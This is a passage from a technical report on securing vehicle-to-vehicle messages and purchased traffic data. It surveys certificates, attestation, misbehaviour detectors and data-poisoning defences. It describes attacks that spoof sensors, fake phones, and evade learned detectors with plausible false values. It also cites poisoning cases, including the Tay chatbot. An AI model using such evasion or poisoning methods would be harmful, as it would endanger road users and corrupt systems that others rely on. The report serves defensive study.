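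Pseudonyms also complicate the investigation. ETSI requires a report format that prevents the Misbehaviour Authority from linking the reporting car's or the reported car's short-term identity to its long-term one. A car with five pseudonyms might therefore appear to be five suspects, or file five complaints against an honest car, unless another authority helps link the pseudonyms. Asavisanu and colleagues give one central authority both the votes and the link between identities and pseudonyms. It can therefore limit each vehicle's votes, but drivers have to trust it not to reconstruct their journeys.

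An authority can exclude a car by refusing it new tickets, but a car with four weeks of stored tickets can keep sending valid messages until they expire. A revocation list can work sooner, because receiving vehicles check each ticket against it, but the list can become long. If each car holds 20 tickets a week for 12 weeks, excluding 1,000 cars takes 240,000 entries. The North American model avoids this with a linkage authority, which supplies secret values when it helps to create the tickets. Once these values are public, a single entry lets receiving vehicles recognise all of a car's remaining tickets. The entry also lets anyone track that car's later messages, and it has no effect in vehicles without the latest list.

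### What operates in 2026

The technical standards are well advanced. The catalogue entry for an older standard, IEEE (2016), lists three current successors from the engineering association IEEE, all approved drafts: 1609.2-2025 for signed messages, 1609.2.1-2026 for managing certificates, and 1609.2.2-2025, a guide to trust between devices whose certificates come from authorities with different policies. ETSI's reporting specification of January 2026 still refers to the 2022 edition of the IEEE message standard, which IEEE has since replaced.

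Europe has a common certificate policy (Release 3.0, May 2024) and a common security policy (September 2023). According to van der Linden (2021), the European system's pilot phase was planned to run from 2018 to 2021. In July 2026, the European Commission's website for publishing the trusted list still carried a notice that the site was being piloted, though this may not apply to the certificates.

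Wille and colleagues interviewed road authorities and certificate providers and found that few certificate systems were fully operating in 2025, with Austria and Germany furthest ahead. Many road authorities lacked specialists and were likely to hire outside companies. Finland was at an earlier stage, and a study by its transport agency, Traficom (2025), aimed to propose the capabilities the country would need.

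Reporting and revocation are harder to assess. ETSI's *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024) gives manufacturers a way to test their equipment, but it does not show that an authority is handling reports from cars on the road. According to ETSI's 2026 specification, Europe's certificate policy deferred the requirements for reporting, but this refers to the policy's 2018 edition and is a poor guide to the current rules. Since certificate systems had limited use in 2025, routine revocation across Europe in 2026 is unlikely.

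5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, reported in *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) that the United States and Canada had no commonly accepted certificate policy in July 2025. Individual certificate providers had written their own. If two providers' root authorities don't trust each other, their customers' cars can't trust each other's messages. A car in one group then couldn't use a true warning about a broken-down vehicle sent by a car in the other group.

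### Secure hardware and remote attestation

A signature can't prove that data came from a particular car if someone can copy the car's private key, because they could then sign data as that car from a server anywhere. Manufacturers can keep the key in a security chip that signs data on request but never releases the key. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), certified security requirements for V2X units in vehicles, written by the Car-2-Car Communication Consortium, an industry group. The certificate applies to the requirements, so each product still needs its own evaluation.

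The chip cannot check whether the position it signs is true. Asavisanu and colleagues assume that an attacker may control all the software and hardware in their own car but can't extract the key. Such an attacker could still feed false positions to the chip and receive valid signatures.

Remote attestation is meant to detect altered software:

1. As the device starts, protected hardware records a hash of each program before it runs.
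2. The operator's server sends the device a new random number.
3. The protected hardware signs the recorded hashes together with that number.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

The random number stops an altered device from reusing an answer it gave before the alteration. However, an intruder who exploits a flaw after start-up may leave the recorded hashes unchanged, and faulty software still passes attestation if it is approved.

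A genuine device can also measure a manipulated scene. If someone did heat the airport thermometer in Paris, attestation would have confirmed that its software was untouched. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) cites a University of South Carolina team that wirelessly made a Tesla Model S detect nonexistent objects or miss real ones. Such an attack can work without changing the car's software.

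The signal can also be altered between the sensor and the protected hardware. An owner could put a small device on the cable from a wheel-speed sensor. The car's computer would then receive and correctly sign a speed of zero while the car travels at 50 km/h. Car networks are open to this kind of interference. Sghaier and colleagues mention a Toyota RAV4 that was stolen in 2022 through an attack on its internal network. Putting the signing chip inside the sensor would protect the signal on the cable, but it would not stop someone from fooling the sensor itself with a heater or a bright light.

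### Records of devices that have met

Phones in a navigation service have no V2X certificates. Wang and colleagues, who put simulated cars on the Waze map, propose using co-location records instead, in which two phones confirm that they were once close together.

The service asks one phone to turn on a Wi-Fi hotspot with a random name, and a second phone reports the name it receives. Wi-Fi has a short range, so a correct report suggests that the phones are close together. In tests with two cars travelling at about 65 mph, the method worked 98% of the time when they were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. A full Wi-Fi scan took one or two seconds.

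Over time, these meetings form a network. Honest phones meet many others, while simulated phones can connect only to each other and to real phones that the attacker carries, which the researchers call gateways. To find the simulated phones, the service starts with a few devices it trusts, such as public Wi-Fi points in hotels. It spreads trust from them along the connections for a few steps, giving more to phones that have met more often. It then divides each phone's trust by its number of connections and ranks the phones by the result.

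The gateways limit how much trust reaches the simulated phones. If one gateway receives one unit of trust and passes all of it to 1,000 simulated phones, each gets an average of 0.001 units. Connecting the phones more closely to each other doesn't increase the total.

#### Simulated results

The researchers simulated 10,000 honest users and usually 1,000 fake ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen fake user ranked below a randomly chosen honest one, where 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing.

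| Attack | Chance that a fake ranks below an honest phone |
|---|---|
| 1,000 fakes, one gateway | More than 98% |
| 1,000 fakes, at least 500 gateways | About 50% |
| 100 fakes, one gateway | 99% |
| 50 fakes, one gateway | 95% |
| 20 fakes, one gateway | 90% |

Hiding 1,000 fakes therefore required at least 500 real phones. To hide 3,000 fakes even partly (a score below 75%), the attacker needed 60,000 connections to honest users, or 120 for each of 500 gateways.

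Small groups are a bigger problem than the researchers suggest. A score of 90% means that, on average, 1,000 of the 10,000 honest phones rank below a given fake, so to exclude a typical member of the group of 20, the service would also have to exclude about 1,000 honest users. One slow car was enough to create a jam on an empty road, so 20 could do considerable damage.

The researchers used a general statistical model to simulate how users met, because they had no suitable records of real journeys. They don't claim Waze would get the same numbers. The attacker's costs may also be lower than they estimate. One real phone might pass the hotspot's name over the internet to many simulated phones that claim to be in the same place, and each would then appear to have met an honest user. The service would need another check to prevent this.

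#### Privacy and adoption

A navigation service already knows where its users are, but co-location records add a lasting history of who has been near whom. Because the hotspot names are random, strangers cannot use them to recognise a phone, although the service can still link each meeting to two accounts. It could reduce the intrusion by deleting the details of each meeting and keeping only the connection between the accounts, but disputed cases would then be harder to investigate.

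The method needs no new hardware, but both phones must run the app, and phone makers must let the app turn on a hotspot with a chosen name. New users start with no connections, and drivers on quiet roads gain them slowly, so honest people may look suspicious where a service most needs their data. The records also can't reveal false data sent from real phones. The 99 phones in the Berlin artist's cart could have met other phones normally and still created a false jam.

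### Signed histories for purchased data

Purchased recordings often pass through several companies, so a signature from the last one reveals little about what happened to the data earlier. A signed provenance record has an entry for each step, with the hash of the data before and after that step, the software used, and the signature of whoever was responsible.

| Step | Hash before | Hash after | Signed by |
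|---|---|---|---|
| Record the clip | – | 71 | Camera |
| Blur faces | 71 | 24 | Seller |
| Shorten the clip | 24 | 58 | Broker |

The buyer computes the hash of the delivered clip, confirms that it is 58, and follows the matching numbers back to the camera. If the broker had substituted another clip without adding an entry, the numbers would not match.

But a seller who removes a cyclist can still sign an entry that says "blur faces". To detect this, the buyer needs the original clip. It can then confirm that the original's hash is 71, run the stated software on it and compare the result with the delivered clip. Checking a random sample may be enough. If the seller has doctored 2.5% of the clips, the smaller share in the vanishing-rider experiment, a sample of 120 has about a 95% chance of including at least one doctored clip. This check works only if the seller has kept the originals. Because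 they show the faces the seller was supposed to hide, an independent auditor may have to make the comparison.

The check also depends on the camera signing the clip before the seller can edit it. A history of each delivered clip doesn't show which clips the seller left out, so it would not expose the supplier who picked only unusually violent stops. But if a camera signs its clips with the numbers 1 to 500 and the buyer receives 40, the buyer knows that 460 are missing and can ask how the seller chose.

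## Checking reports against other evidence

Certificates and signed histories do not establish whether a report is true. Misbehaviour detection means checking V2X messages for false content, whether or not the sender has valid certificates. The simplest checks need only arithmetic, while the most demanding compare sensor data from several vehicles many times a second.

### Physical plausibility

Suppose a car sends one message a second and gives its speed as 14 m/s, about 50 km/h.

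| Time | Reported position along the road | Speed implied by the positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | – |
| 1 s | 14 m | 14 m/s |
| 2 s | 28 m | 14 m/s |
| 3 s | 128 m | 100 m/s (360 km/h) |

An ordinary car could not have reached the last position. The implied speed also contradicts the reported 14 m/s, and reaching it would have required an acceleration of 86 m/s², almost nine times that of gravity. The receiving vehicle can detect these problems at once, without training data or help from other cars.

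A check that calculates speed from reported positions has to allow for ordinary positioning error. If each position can be wrong by 2 metres, the distance between two positions can be wrong by 4 metres. Over one second, that changes the calculated speed by 4 m/s. Over a tenth of a second, it changes it by 40 m/s, so a parked car could appear to be doing 144 km/h. Consecutive positioning errors are usually similar, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a receiving vehicle can still check speed more reliably by comparing positions over a longer period. The longer period also gives an attacker more time before the check detects false reports.

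Another simple check uses radio range. Cars broadcast their routine messages directly, so a receiving vehicle can reject a sender that claims to be farther away than the radio could reach. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl found in *VeReMi* (2018) that this check and a simple speed check complement each other because they catch different attacks. The table assumes a radio range of 800 metres.

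| False report | Range check | Speed check |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby car jumps 100 metres in a second | Passes | Fails |
| A car drives steadily, 5 km away | Fails | Passes |
| A car drives steadily, 50 metres from its true position | Passes | Passes |

A map might expose the constant 50-metre error by showing that the car would be inside a building. If the error only moves the car into the next lane, the receiving vehicle needs a sensor that can detect whether anything is there.

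Plausibility checks can also reject true reports. A car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops in a tenth of a second decelerates at about 140 m/s². A filter that discards any deceleration above 10 m/s², roughly the limit of good brakes, would discard the report of the crash.

### Learned detectors

Engineers set each limit in a fixed rule by hand, whereas a learned detector finds patterns in example messages. Researchers can get such examples from VeReMi, a family of simulated message logs. The project's overview page, *Datasets*, lists three releases. The original, from 2018, has five attacks that falsify positions. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added realistic sensor errors and more attacks, including false speeds, delayed messages and Sybil attacks. In each of its simulations, 30% of the vehicles are attackers.

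*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated traffic of Luxembourg with that of Ingolstadt in Germany. The dataset covers city streets and motorways, with normal, cautious and aggressive drivers. It has 15 attack types, six of them new, such as reporting a reversed heading or pretending to brake. Attackers make up 20% of the vehicles. The training and test data come from different parts of the city, so a detector can't score well by memorising streets. Hermann and colleagues report that the attacks in this dataset are harder to detect than those in the 2020 release.

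The NextGen labels mark an attacker's message as legitimate if it deviates from the truth by less than a set amount. A detector is therefore not penalized for missing small falsifications, even though shifts of half a metre were enough to make a simulated car brake.

The researchers also added the attacks after the traffic simulation had finished, so no car in the data reacts to a false message. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which cars do react. In one recorded sequence, a car responded to a false message and then accurately broadcast its new movement, and that broadcast influenced another car. A perfect misbehaviour detector would accept the second message because its content is true.

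#### Scores with complete and partial data

Studies often report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of false messages that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that really are false:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that flags 90 of 100 false messages but also flags 30 true ones has a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.82.

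In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) compared two detectors on simulated VeReMi messages. One is a neural network that processes messages in sequence and keeps a record of its earlier decisions. It learns from rewards and is penalized more for a missed attack than for a false alarm. The other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and treats each short series of messages separately. The researchers then deleted up to 20% of the values at random to imitate lost messages and sensor faults.

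| Falsification | Neural network, complete data | Neural network, 20% missing | Decision trees, complete data | Decision trees, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position repeated | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Constant position error | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

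The neural network's scores fell much less when the gaps followed a pattern, staying at 0.80 or above with 20% of the values missing. Real gaps probably follow patterns, since buildings block the radio signal in the same places every time.

An attacker can also exploit missing data. Sedar and Kalalas filled missing values with false ones calculated to look typical of normal traffic. In the random-speed test, this attack evaded the neural network in 58 to 78% of attempts and the decision trees in at most 35%. The neural network's overall accuracy was still around 90%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy could easily miss this weakness.

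The study does not test kinds of attack absent from the training data. A detector trained on repeated positions has no example of a reversed heading, so its high scores are weak evidence of how it would handle one. Researchers could train a detector on the 2020 release and test it on the six new attacks from 2026.

A detector that learns what normal messages look like can flag departures from them without needing examples of attacks. *VehiGAN* uses this approach but warns that an attacker can adjust false data until such a detector accepts it. It therefore combines several detectors, so that the attacker has to deceive more than one model.

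### Comparing what vehicles perceive

The VeReMi messages describe the sender itself. In cooperative perception, a sender also reports other objects, and a report of a nonexistent car can give a plausible speed. The receiving vehicle therefore has to compare the report with sensor data.

#### Occupancy maps

In CAD, the defence by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, each vehicle makes an occupancy map, which marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. The vehicles share these maps and check them against the combined detections. An inserted car appears on ground that a map marks as free, while a removed car leaves an occupied area where the combined detections show no object. In simulation, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks on shared perception and raised false alarms in 3% of honest cases.

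The maps never match exactly, so CAD ignores small conflicts. Zhang, Zhang and Mao, who later tested CAD against their position-shifting attack, put the threshold at about 2.7 square metres. A nonexistent car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers 8.1 square metres of free ground, well over the threshold, but a small sideways shift in a car's position stays below it. In single-frame tests on simulated data, CAD caught 47 to 73% of shifts between half a metre and two metres, but under 5% of smaller shifts.

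On recorded road data, it caught only 21.5% of the larger shifts. The maps came from real lidar scans and often disagreed even without an attack, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%.

#### Sampling partners

ROBOSAC, an earlier defence, looks for a group of partners whose data the receiving vehicle can safely use. It picks partners at random, combines their data with the receiving vehicle's own, and compares the result with what that vehicle perceives alone. If the two differ too much, it tries another group.

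Suppose two of four partners are dishonest and the receiving vehicle has to pick two to use. Only one of the six possible pairs contains only honest partners, so finding it takes six random draws on average, and the vehicle must rerun its perception software for each draw. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, simulated groups of five vehicles and found that ROBOSAC averaged 7.1 checks per frame. The worst frame took 46, which would be hard to complete in the tenth of a second before the next frame.

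Honest partners also change the result, because they can detect things the receiving vehicle can't. If ROBOSAC tolerates only small differences, it will reject the partners that contribute most.

#### Trust weights

LUCIA, a defense that Chenyi Wang and colleagues developed alongside the SOMBRA attack, keeps all the partner vehicles but reduces the influence of suspicious ones. It measures how much each vehicle's feature map differs from the others, converts the difference into a trust score, and uses the score to adjust the attention weights.

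In a simplified example, one of five vehicles manipulates its features to get 83% of the weight, leaving the other four with about 4% each. If LUCIA gives the attacker a trust score of 0.05 and the others a score of 1, and multiplies each weight by the score, the attacker's share falls to about 20%, the same as it would have been without the manipulation. In the study, LUCIA succeeded against 94.93% of targeted attacks and reduced the removal of all objects at once by more than 90%.

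LUCIA is weak against small, local changes because it averages the differences over the whole feature map. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, the map had about 140,000 cells, and their attack altered about 50 of them. The attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

#### Safety-critical objects

PoseGuard, the defence that Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose, examines individual objects:

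1. It selects objects that could affect the receiving vehicle's driving. One way is to move each detected object by half a metre in software and see whether the planned path changes.
2. It compares the combined detection of each selected object with what the receiving vehicle detects alone, and skips the object if they agree.
3. For the remaining objects, it compares the vehicles' features only in the area around the object, and raises an alarm if they differ more than in 95% of honest cases.

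This avoids diluting a local change across the whole map. With this approach, PoseGuard detected most of the simulated position shifts and about half of the recorded ones, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

PoseGuard works mainly because attackers amplify the false features to outweigh the honest ones, but they don't have to. In simulated single-frame tests without amplification, the attack still moved the object close to the intended position in 42 to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9 to 15%. Amplification raised the attack's success to between 59 and 90%, so a patient attacker might accept a lower success rate to be much harder to detect. PoseGuard also only detects attacks, and the paper leaves open how the car should recover the object's true position.

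### Checking without a trusted vehicle

ROBOSAC and PoseGuard use the receiving vehicle's own perception as a reference. But an attacker can interfere with that vehicle's lidar, for example with a laser. Yu and colleagues therefore propose Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference (PRBI), which treats every vehicle as a possible source of false data. It uses the previous frame as its reference, because most objects move little in a tenth of a second.

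PRBI measures how similar two frames are by matching their detected objects:

similarity = matched objects ÷ (objects now + objects before − matched objects)

If each frame has ten objects and nine of them match, the similarity is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. In the simulated tests, honest frames scored around 0.8 and attacked frames rarely exceeded 0.3. PRBI raises the alarm below 0.35 and then works as follows:

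1. It divides all the vehicles, including the receiving one, into two groups.
2. It combines the data within each group and compares each result with the last accepted frame.
3. If a group's result is similar enough, every vehicle in that group gets a pass.
4. It uses the record of passes over several frames to estimate how many attackers there are and which vehicles they are.

The estimate of the number of attackers, k, depends on η, the share of all the individual checks that passed:

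k = log₂(1 ÷ η)

This formula comes from random grouping. Each attacker has a one in two chance of being in the other group, so a group has no attackers half the time if there is one attacker, a quarter of the time if there are two and an eighth of the time if there are three. If ten of 40 individual checks have passed, η is 0.25. Since 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 = 2², PRBI infers two attackers.

PRBI soon stops grouping vehicles at random and puts the most suspicious ones together, which corrects its estimate of the number of attackers. Suppose there are two attackers and PRBI estimates one. It isolates one vehicle, so at least one attacker remains in the other group. Neither group passes, so η falls and the estimate rises. Once PRBI isolates both attackers, the other group passes and the estimate stops rising. Attackers whose attacks always disrupt the result never receive a pass, so their records soon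 stand out.

#### Results and limits

In simulations with five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, about a third as many as ROBOSAC. It identified all the attackers, usually within about four frames. In one setting, with two attackers, it wrongly excluded about 6% of the honest vehicles.

In a typical test, two attackers reduced a standard measure of detection precision from 80.7 to 17.0, and PRBI restored it to 68.9. A vehicle driving alone scored 56.4, so cooperation with PRBI still helped during the attack. Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that PRBI restored precision to 79.4 to 86.9% of its level before the attack, but their results show that these figures are the share of the lost precision that PRBI recovered.

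PRBI takes much longer to reach a stable estimate with larger groups. It needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, which is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds at ten frames a second. PRBI can exclude some suspects before then, but many encounters between cars end sooner.

PRBI does not rely on the receiving vehicle being trustworthy, but it assumes that the first frame is correct. If an attacker has already corrupted that frame, genuine data will look wrong by comparison and may fail the check. The receiving vehicle could use only its own sensors for the first frame, but the method would then rely on that vehicle being trustworthy.

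The similarity test also misses small attacks. If an attacker removes one of ten objects and the other nine match, the similarity is 9 ÷ (9 + 10 − 9) = 0.9, which is higher than in many frames with no attack. About half of the ten objects would have to change before PRBI raised an alarm. Yu and colleagues tested attacks that disrupt detection in general, and argue that an attack that leaves the similarity high has not significantly affected perception. That may be true on average over all objects, but missing even one pedestrian is significant for a driver.

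### Reputation

Reputation systems use a sender's past behaviour to decide whether to accept its next report. In CATS, a system by Asavisanu and colleagues, a receiving vehicle compares each partner's data with its own sensor data. It votes for the partner if the two agree and against it if they clearly disagree. If its own sensor data is inconclusive, it doesn't vote.

A central authority collects the votes and classifies each vehicle as trusted, untrusted or banned. Other vehicles use data from a trusted vehicle to make driving decisions. They check data from an untrusted vehicle but don't use it for those decisions, and the vehicle can regain trust if its reports prove accurate. A banned vehicle loses its certificates and can't take part.

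In CATS, a vehicle can become untrusted quickly, but a ban requires negative votes in at least two separate periods, which lasted 20 seconds each in the tests. A single mistake by another car's sensors therefore can't get an honest car banned. CATS also limits how often a vehicle can vote against others, so two dishonest cars can still get an honest one banned, but they must then wait before doing it again.

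The team tested CATS in traffic simulations of Berlin and Boston with more than 27,000 vehicles at a time. On average, CATS banned a misbehaving vehicle in less than 58 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 800 metres in 58 seconds and may meet many other vehicles.

The untrusted category reduces the harm during this delay. In a Boston simulation where 5% of vehicles misbehaved, about 0.05% of false messages got through, compared with 0.60% when the researchers removed the category. With or without it, CATS wrongly blocked about 0.7% of true messages. The researchers did not simulate transmission delays or lost messages, so a real system would probably react more slowly.

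No reputation system can stop the first false report from a car with a good record, and one report may be enough to cause emergency braking. A reputation system can also penalise an honest car for having better sensors. If only that car detects a dark tyre on the road, the other cars may vote against its correct report.

### What a 3% false-alarm rate means

CAD's results, 91.5% detection and 3% false alarms, describe how it treats attacks and honest data separately. A driver or operator who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, which also depends on how common attacks are:

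share of alarms that are real = a × d ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of checks that involve an attack, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies CAD's simulated rates to 100,000 checks.

| Checks that involve an attack | Attacks detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,450 | 2,100 | 93% |
| 20% | 18,300 | 2,400 | 88% |
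| 2% | 1,830 | 2,940 | 38% |
| 0.2% | 183 | 2,994 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

The first two rows match the shares of attackers in the two most recent VeReMi releases. At those shares, almost every alarm would be real. The lowest share of misbehaving vehicles in the CATS simulations was 0.2%, at which about 16 in 17 alarms would be false. Asavisanu and colleagues deliberately chose shares higher than they expect on real roads.

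The F1 score changes in the same way. A detector with a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1% scores 0.98 if 30% of messages are false, but only 0.28 if 0.2% are. Scores from a dataset with many attackers therefore can't predict how useful an alarm would be on the road.

False alarms also add up over time. If a car makes ten checks a second, a 3% false alarm rate produces 1,080 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one an hour if the errors were independent (0.03³ × 36,000). The chance of detecting an attack in its first three frames would then be about 77% (0.915³). But a badly aligned lidar tends to make the same error in every frame, so waiting would remove fewer false alarms than this.

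Checking fewer objects also reduces the chance of a false alarm, which is another advantage of PoseGuard's approach. With a 5% false-alarm rate per object, checking 20 nearby objects gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, again assuming independent errors. If only two of the objects could affect the car's path, checking just those two lowers the chance to about 10%.

### Blind spots

Shared data is hardest to check where it is most useful, in places the receiving vehicle can't see. The staged attack with the nonexistent car, supposedly hidden behind another vehicle, would cause trouble for each method in a different way:

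- A plausibility check accepts the false car if the attacker gives it an ordinary speed and path.
- The receiving vehicle's occupancy map marks the hidden area as unknown, so the false car does not conflict with it.
- ROBOSAC and LUCIA look for differences between vehicles, but an honest partner with a better view also produces different data.
- PoseGuard has no detection from the receiving vehicle's own sensors to compare with the shared one.
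- In PRBI, one extra car among ten matching objects leaves the similarity at 0.91.
- CATS records no vote, because the receiving vehicle can't confirm or contradict the report.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that attacks in blind spots are hard to detect but usually have little effect, because hidden objects tend to be far away. In the example they examined, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the receiving vehicle. Their argument seems reasonable for a false car several lanes away, but a receiving vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, so a false car about to cross its path at that distance could still make it brake hard.

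A third vehicle or a roadside sensor with a clear view can provide the missing evidence. If the vehicle that blocks the view is honest and shares its occupancy map, CAD can find that the reported car is in space the map marks as free. Such checks are possible more often when more cars have the equipment to share data. Suppose four other cars are near a junction and each has a 30% chance of a clear view. If all of them share data, there is a 76% chance that at least one can check the report. If only one car in ten has the equipment, the chance falls to about 11%.

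The receiving vehicle can sometimes check a report later. A driver warned about a broken-down car beyond a bend will soon see whether it is there, and the vehicle can then vote on the sender. This check comes too late for the decision to brake, and it works poorly for moving objects, because a car that was supposedly crossing the junction could have driven away. An attacker could therefore report accurately on everything other cars can see, collect their favourable votes, and send false data only about places those cars can't see.

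## Limiting the harm that bad data can do

Some false reports will pass every check, such as a report of a nonexistent car in a place that nobody else can see. The harm they do depends on what the system lets them change.

### What an outside report may trigger

A sensible rule is that outside data may make a vehicle more cautious but may not cancel a hazard that its own sensors detect.

| Receiving vehicle's own sensors | Outside report | Response |
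|---|---|---|
| Detect an obstacle | Road is clear | Brake as if there were no report |
| Cannot see the area | Road is clear | Keep to the speed that the blocked view requires |
| Cannot see the area | Obstacle ahead | Slow down gently and prepare to stop |
| See an empty road | Obstacle ahead | Slow down slightly at most, and report the conflict |

A vehicle can keep shared data from hiding objects that its own sensors detect by running a detector on its own sensor data alone and keeping those results separate from the results based on shared data. The SOMBRA attack could hide a car in the receiving vehicle's line of sight because the false features outweighed the vehicle's own before detection began. A separate list of objects would still contain that car, but the vehicle would have to run its detection software twice in each cycle.

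The third row of the table need not mean hard braking. Suppose a vehicle at 50 km/h can see 30 metres of road before a bend and receives a warning of a stopped car beyond it. If the vehicle reacts in half a second and brakes at a moderate 3 m/s², it needs this distance to stop from speed v:

stopping distance = 0.5 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 3)

The result is 30 metres at 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. The warning therefore justifies slowing by 7 km/h. If the warning is true, the vehicle can stop comfortably once the car comes into view. A vehicle that always drove slowly enough to stop within the distance it could see would not need the warning, but many drivers go faster than that. A moving car about to cross the vehicle's path may leave less room to stop.

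### The cost of false caution

Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. If the following driver copies the vehicle's braking after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, slowing from 50 to 43 km/h shortens the gap by about 3 metres, while stopping completely shortens it by about 21 metres. A car 15 metres behind would stay clear in the first case but hit the vehicle in the second.

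Designers can compare the two possible mistakes. Braking is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × F

If braking for a real obstacle prevents 100 times as much harm as braking for nothing causes, a vehicle should brake whenever the chance that an obstacle report is true is above about 1%. But attackers can lower that chance by sending false reports. If they sent 299 of every 300 reports, it would fall to 0.33%, and the vehicle would ignore the true report along with the false ones. Limiting how often one sender can trigger a response reduces this problem, provided the sender cannot evade the limit by switching pseudonyms.

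A planner can also respond to uncertainty without stopping. *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) describes a planner that limits the probability of a collision and otherwise tries to make progress. In one simulated scenario, the receiving vehicle had to turn right at a junction where one stopped car was hidden and a second reported car did not exist. It avoided the real car and identified the sender of the false report. Redmill and Srinivasan tested the planner in four scenarios, which show that the approach can work but not how often it would brake unnecessarily.

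A traffic signal causes delay when it holds a green light for a car that isn't there. In the earlier example of the I-SIG controller, one invented car kept 20 real ones waiting an extra 25 seconds each, for a total delay of 500 seconds. If one unconfirmed car could extend a green light by no more than five seconds, the total would be 100 seconds. However, the same limit would sometimes make a real car that arrives late wait for the next green.

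A navigation service that receives an unconfirmed report of a jam can also divert most drivers but continue to send one in ten along the original road. Their speeds will soon show whether the jam exists, whereas diverting everyone would leave the service with no honest reports from that road. If the jam is real, the drivers sent into it lose time for the benefit of the others.

### Limits on one supplier's weight

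An operator can also cap the weight of each supplier in a combined estimate:

largest shift = cap × largest error that passes the checks

Suppose traffic is moving at 45 mph and one supplier, which provides 80% of the data, reports 5 mph. A plain average gives 13 mph. If that supplier's weight is capped at 20%, the estimate is 37 mph (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 45).

Capping a supplier's weight at 20% also limits the influence of correct data. On a road where nobody else has data, the remaining 80% comes from the road's usual speed. If that is 45 mph, a jam reported at 5 mph appears as 37 mph even when it is real. The operator can raise the cap when independent evidence supports the report. It also has to apply the cap to the original source of the data, because otherwise three brokers reselling the same fleet's records would give that fleet 60% of the weight.

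Caps on a source's weight matter especially when the weight depends on the sender's stated precision. Redmill and Srinivasan combine detections by inverse variance, so a detection with half the uncertainty gets four times the weight. Suppose the receiving vehicle and an honest partner each locate an object to within 1 metre, and an attacker claims a precision of 0.2 metres. The weights are 1, 1 and 25, so the attacker has 93% of the total. If the attacker's position is wrong by 5 metres, the combined position is wrong by 4.6 metres. Capping the attacker's share at one third would reduce the error to 1.7 metres. Redmill and Srinivasan instead compare reports where fields of view overlap, give each source a trust score, and exclude untrusted sources before combining the data.

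### Working without the feed

An operator can reject a feed's data only if the system can run without that feed. The software therefore needs an age limit, after which it treats the last value as missing, and a fallback, such as the usual speed for that hour. The fallback should come from another source, because a long-running error in the supplier's live feed will also be in its archive. Operators can test the fallback by switching the feed off on a quiet day.

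### Quarantine before training

All the real poisoning cases NIST lists involved models that learned continuously from new data. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours of learning from Twitter users. Attackers also sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal. None of these cases involved vehicles. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

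Decisions may need new data within seconds, but training can usually wait. An operator can use a batch for decisions while quarantining it in storage that the training software cannot read. Over the following weeks, readings from a road detector may contradict the batch, or the supplier may report a fault, before the model trains on it. However, the delay also makes the model learn about new road layouts later.

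Attackers can benefit from knowing when an operator collects its training data. The guidance from NSA and its partners describes this weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. Someone who inserts false text just before a copy is made can get it into the published version before other editors correct it. One analysis estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest randomising the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. An operator that retrains monthly could similarly choose its cut-off date at random.

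The guidance also advises organisations not to store suspicious data. This seems too strict for road data, because a recording of a real wrong-way driver may look suspicious, and investigators need the original records to trace an attack. Organisations can instead quarantine suspicious data, which preserves these records without letting them affect the model.

Before releasing a batch from quarantine, the operator can train one model with it and one without it, then compare both on trusted reference data. NIST describes an early version of this test that examines every sample separately and rejects any that lowers accuracy, which would take a great deal of computation for millions of recordings. Testing whole batches takes less computation but may discard many good records along with a few bad ones.

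The smaller the reference set, the larger a drop in accuracy must be for the comparison to detect it reliably. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 400 cases will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400)), so a one-point drop may be due to chance. With 10,000 cases, the typical error is 0.3 points.

### Releasing and withdrawing a model

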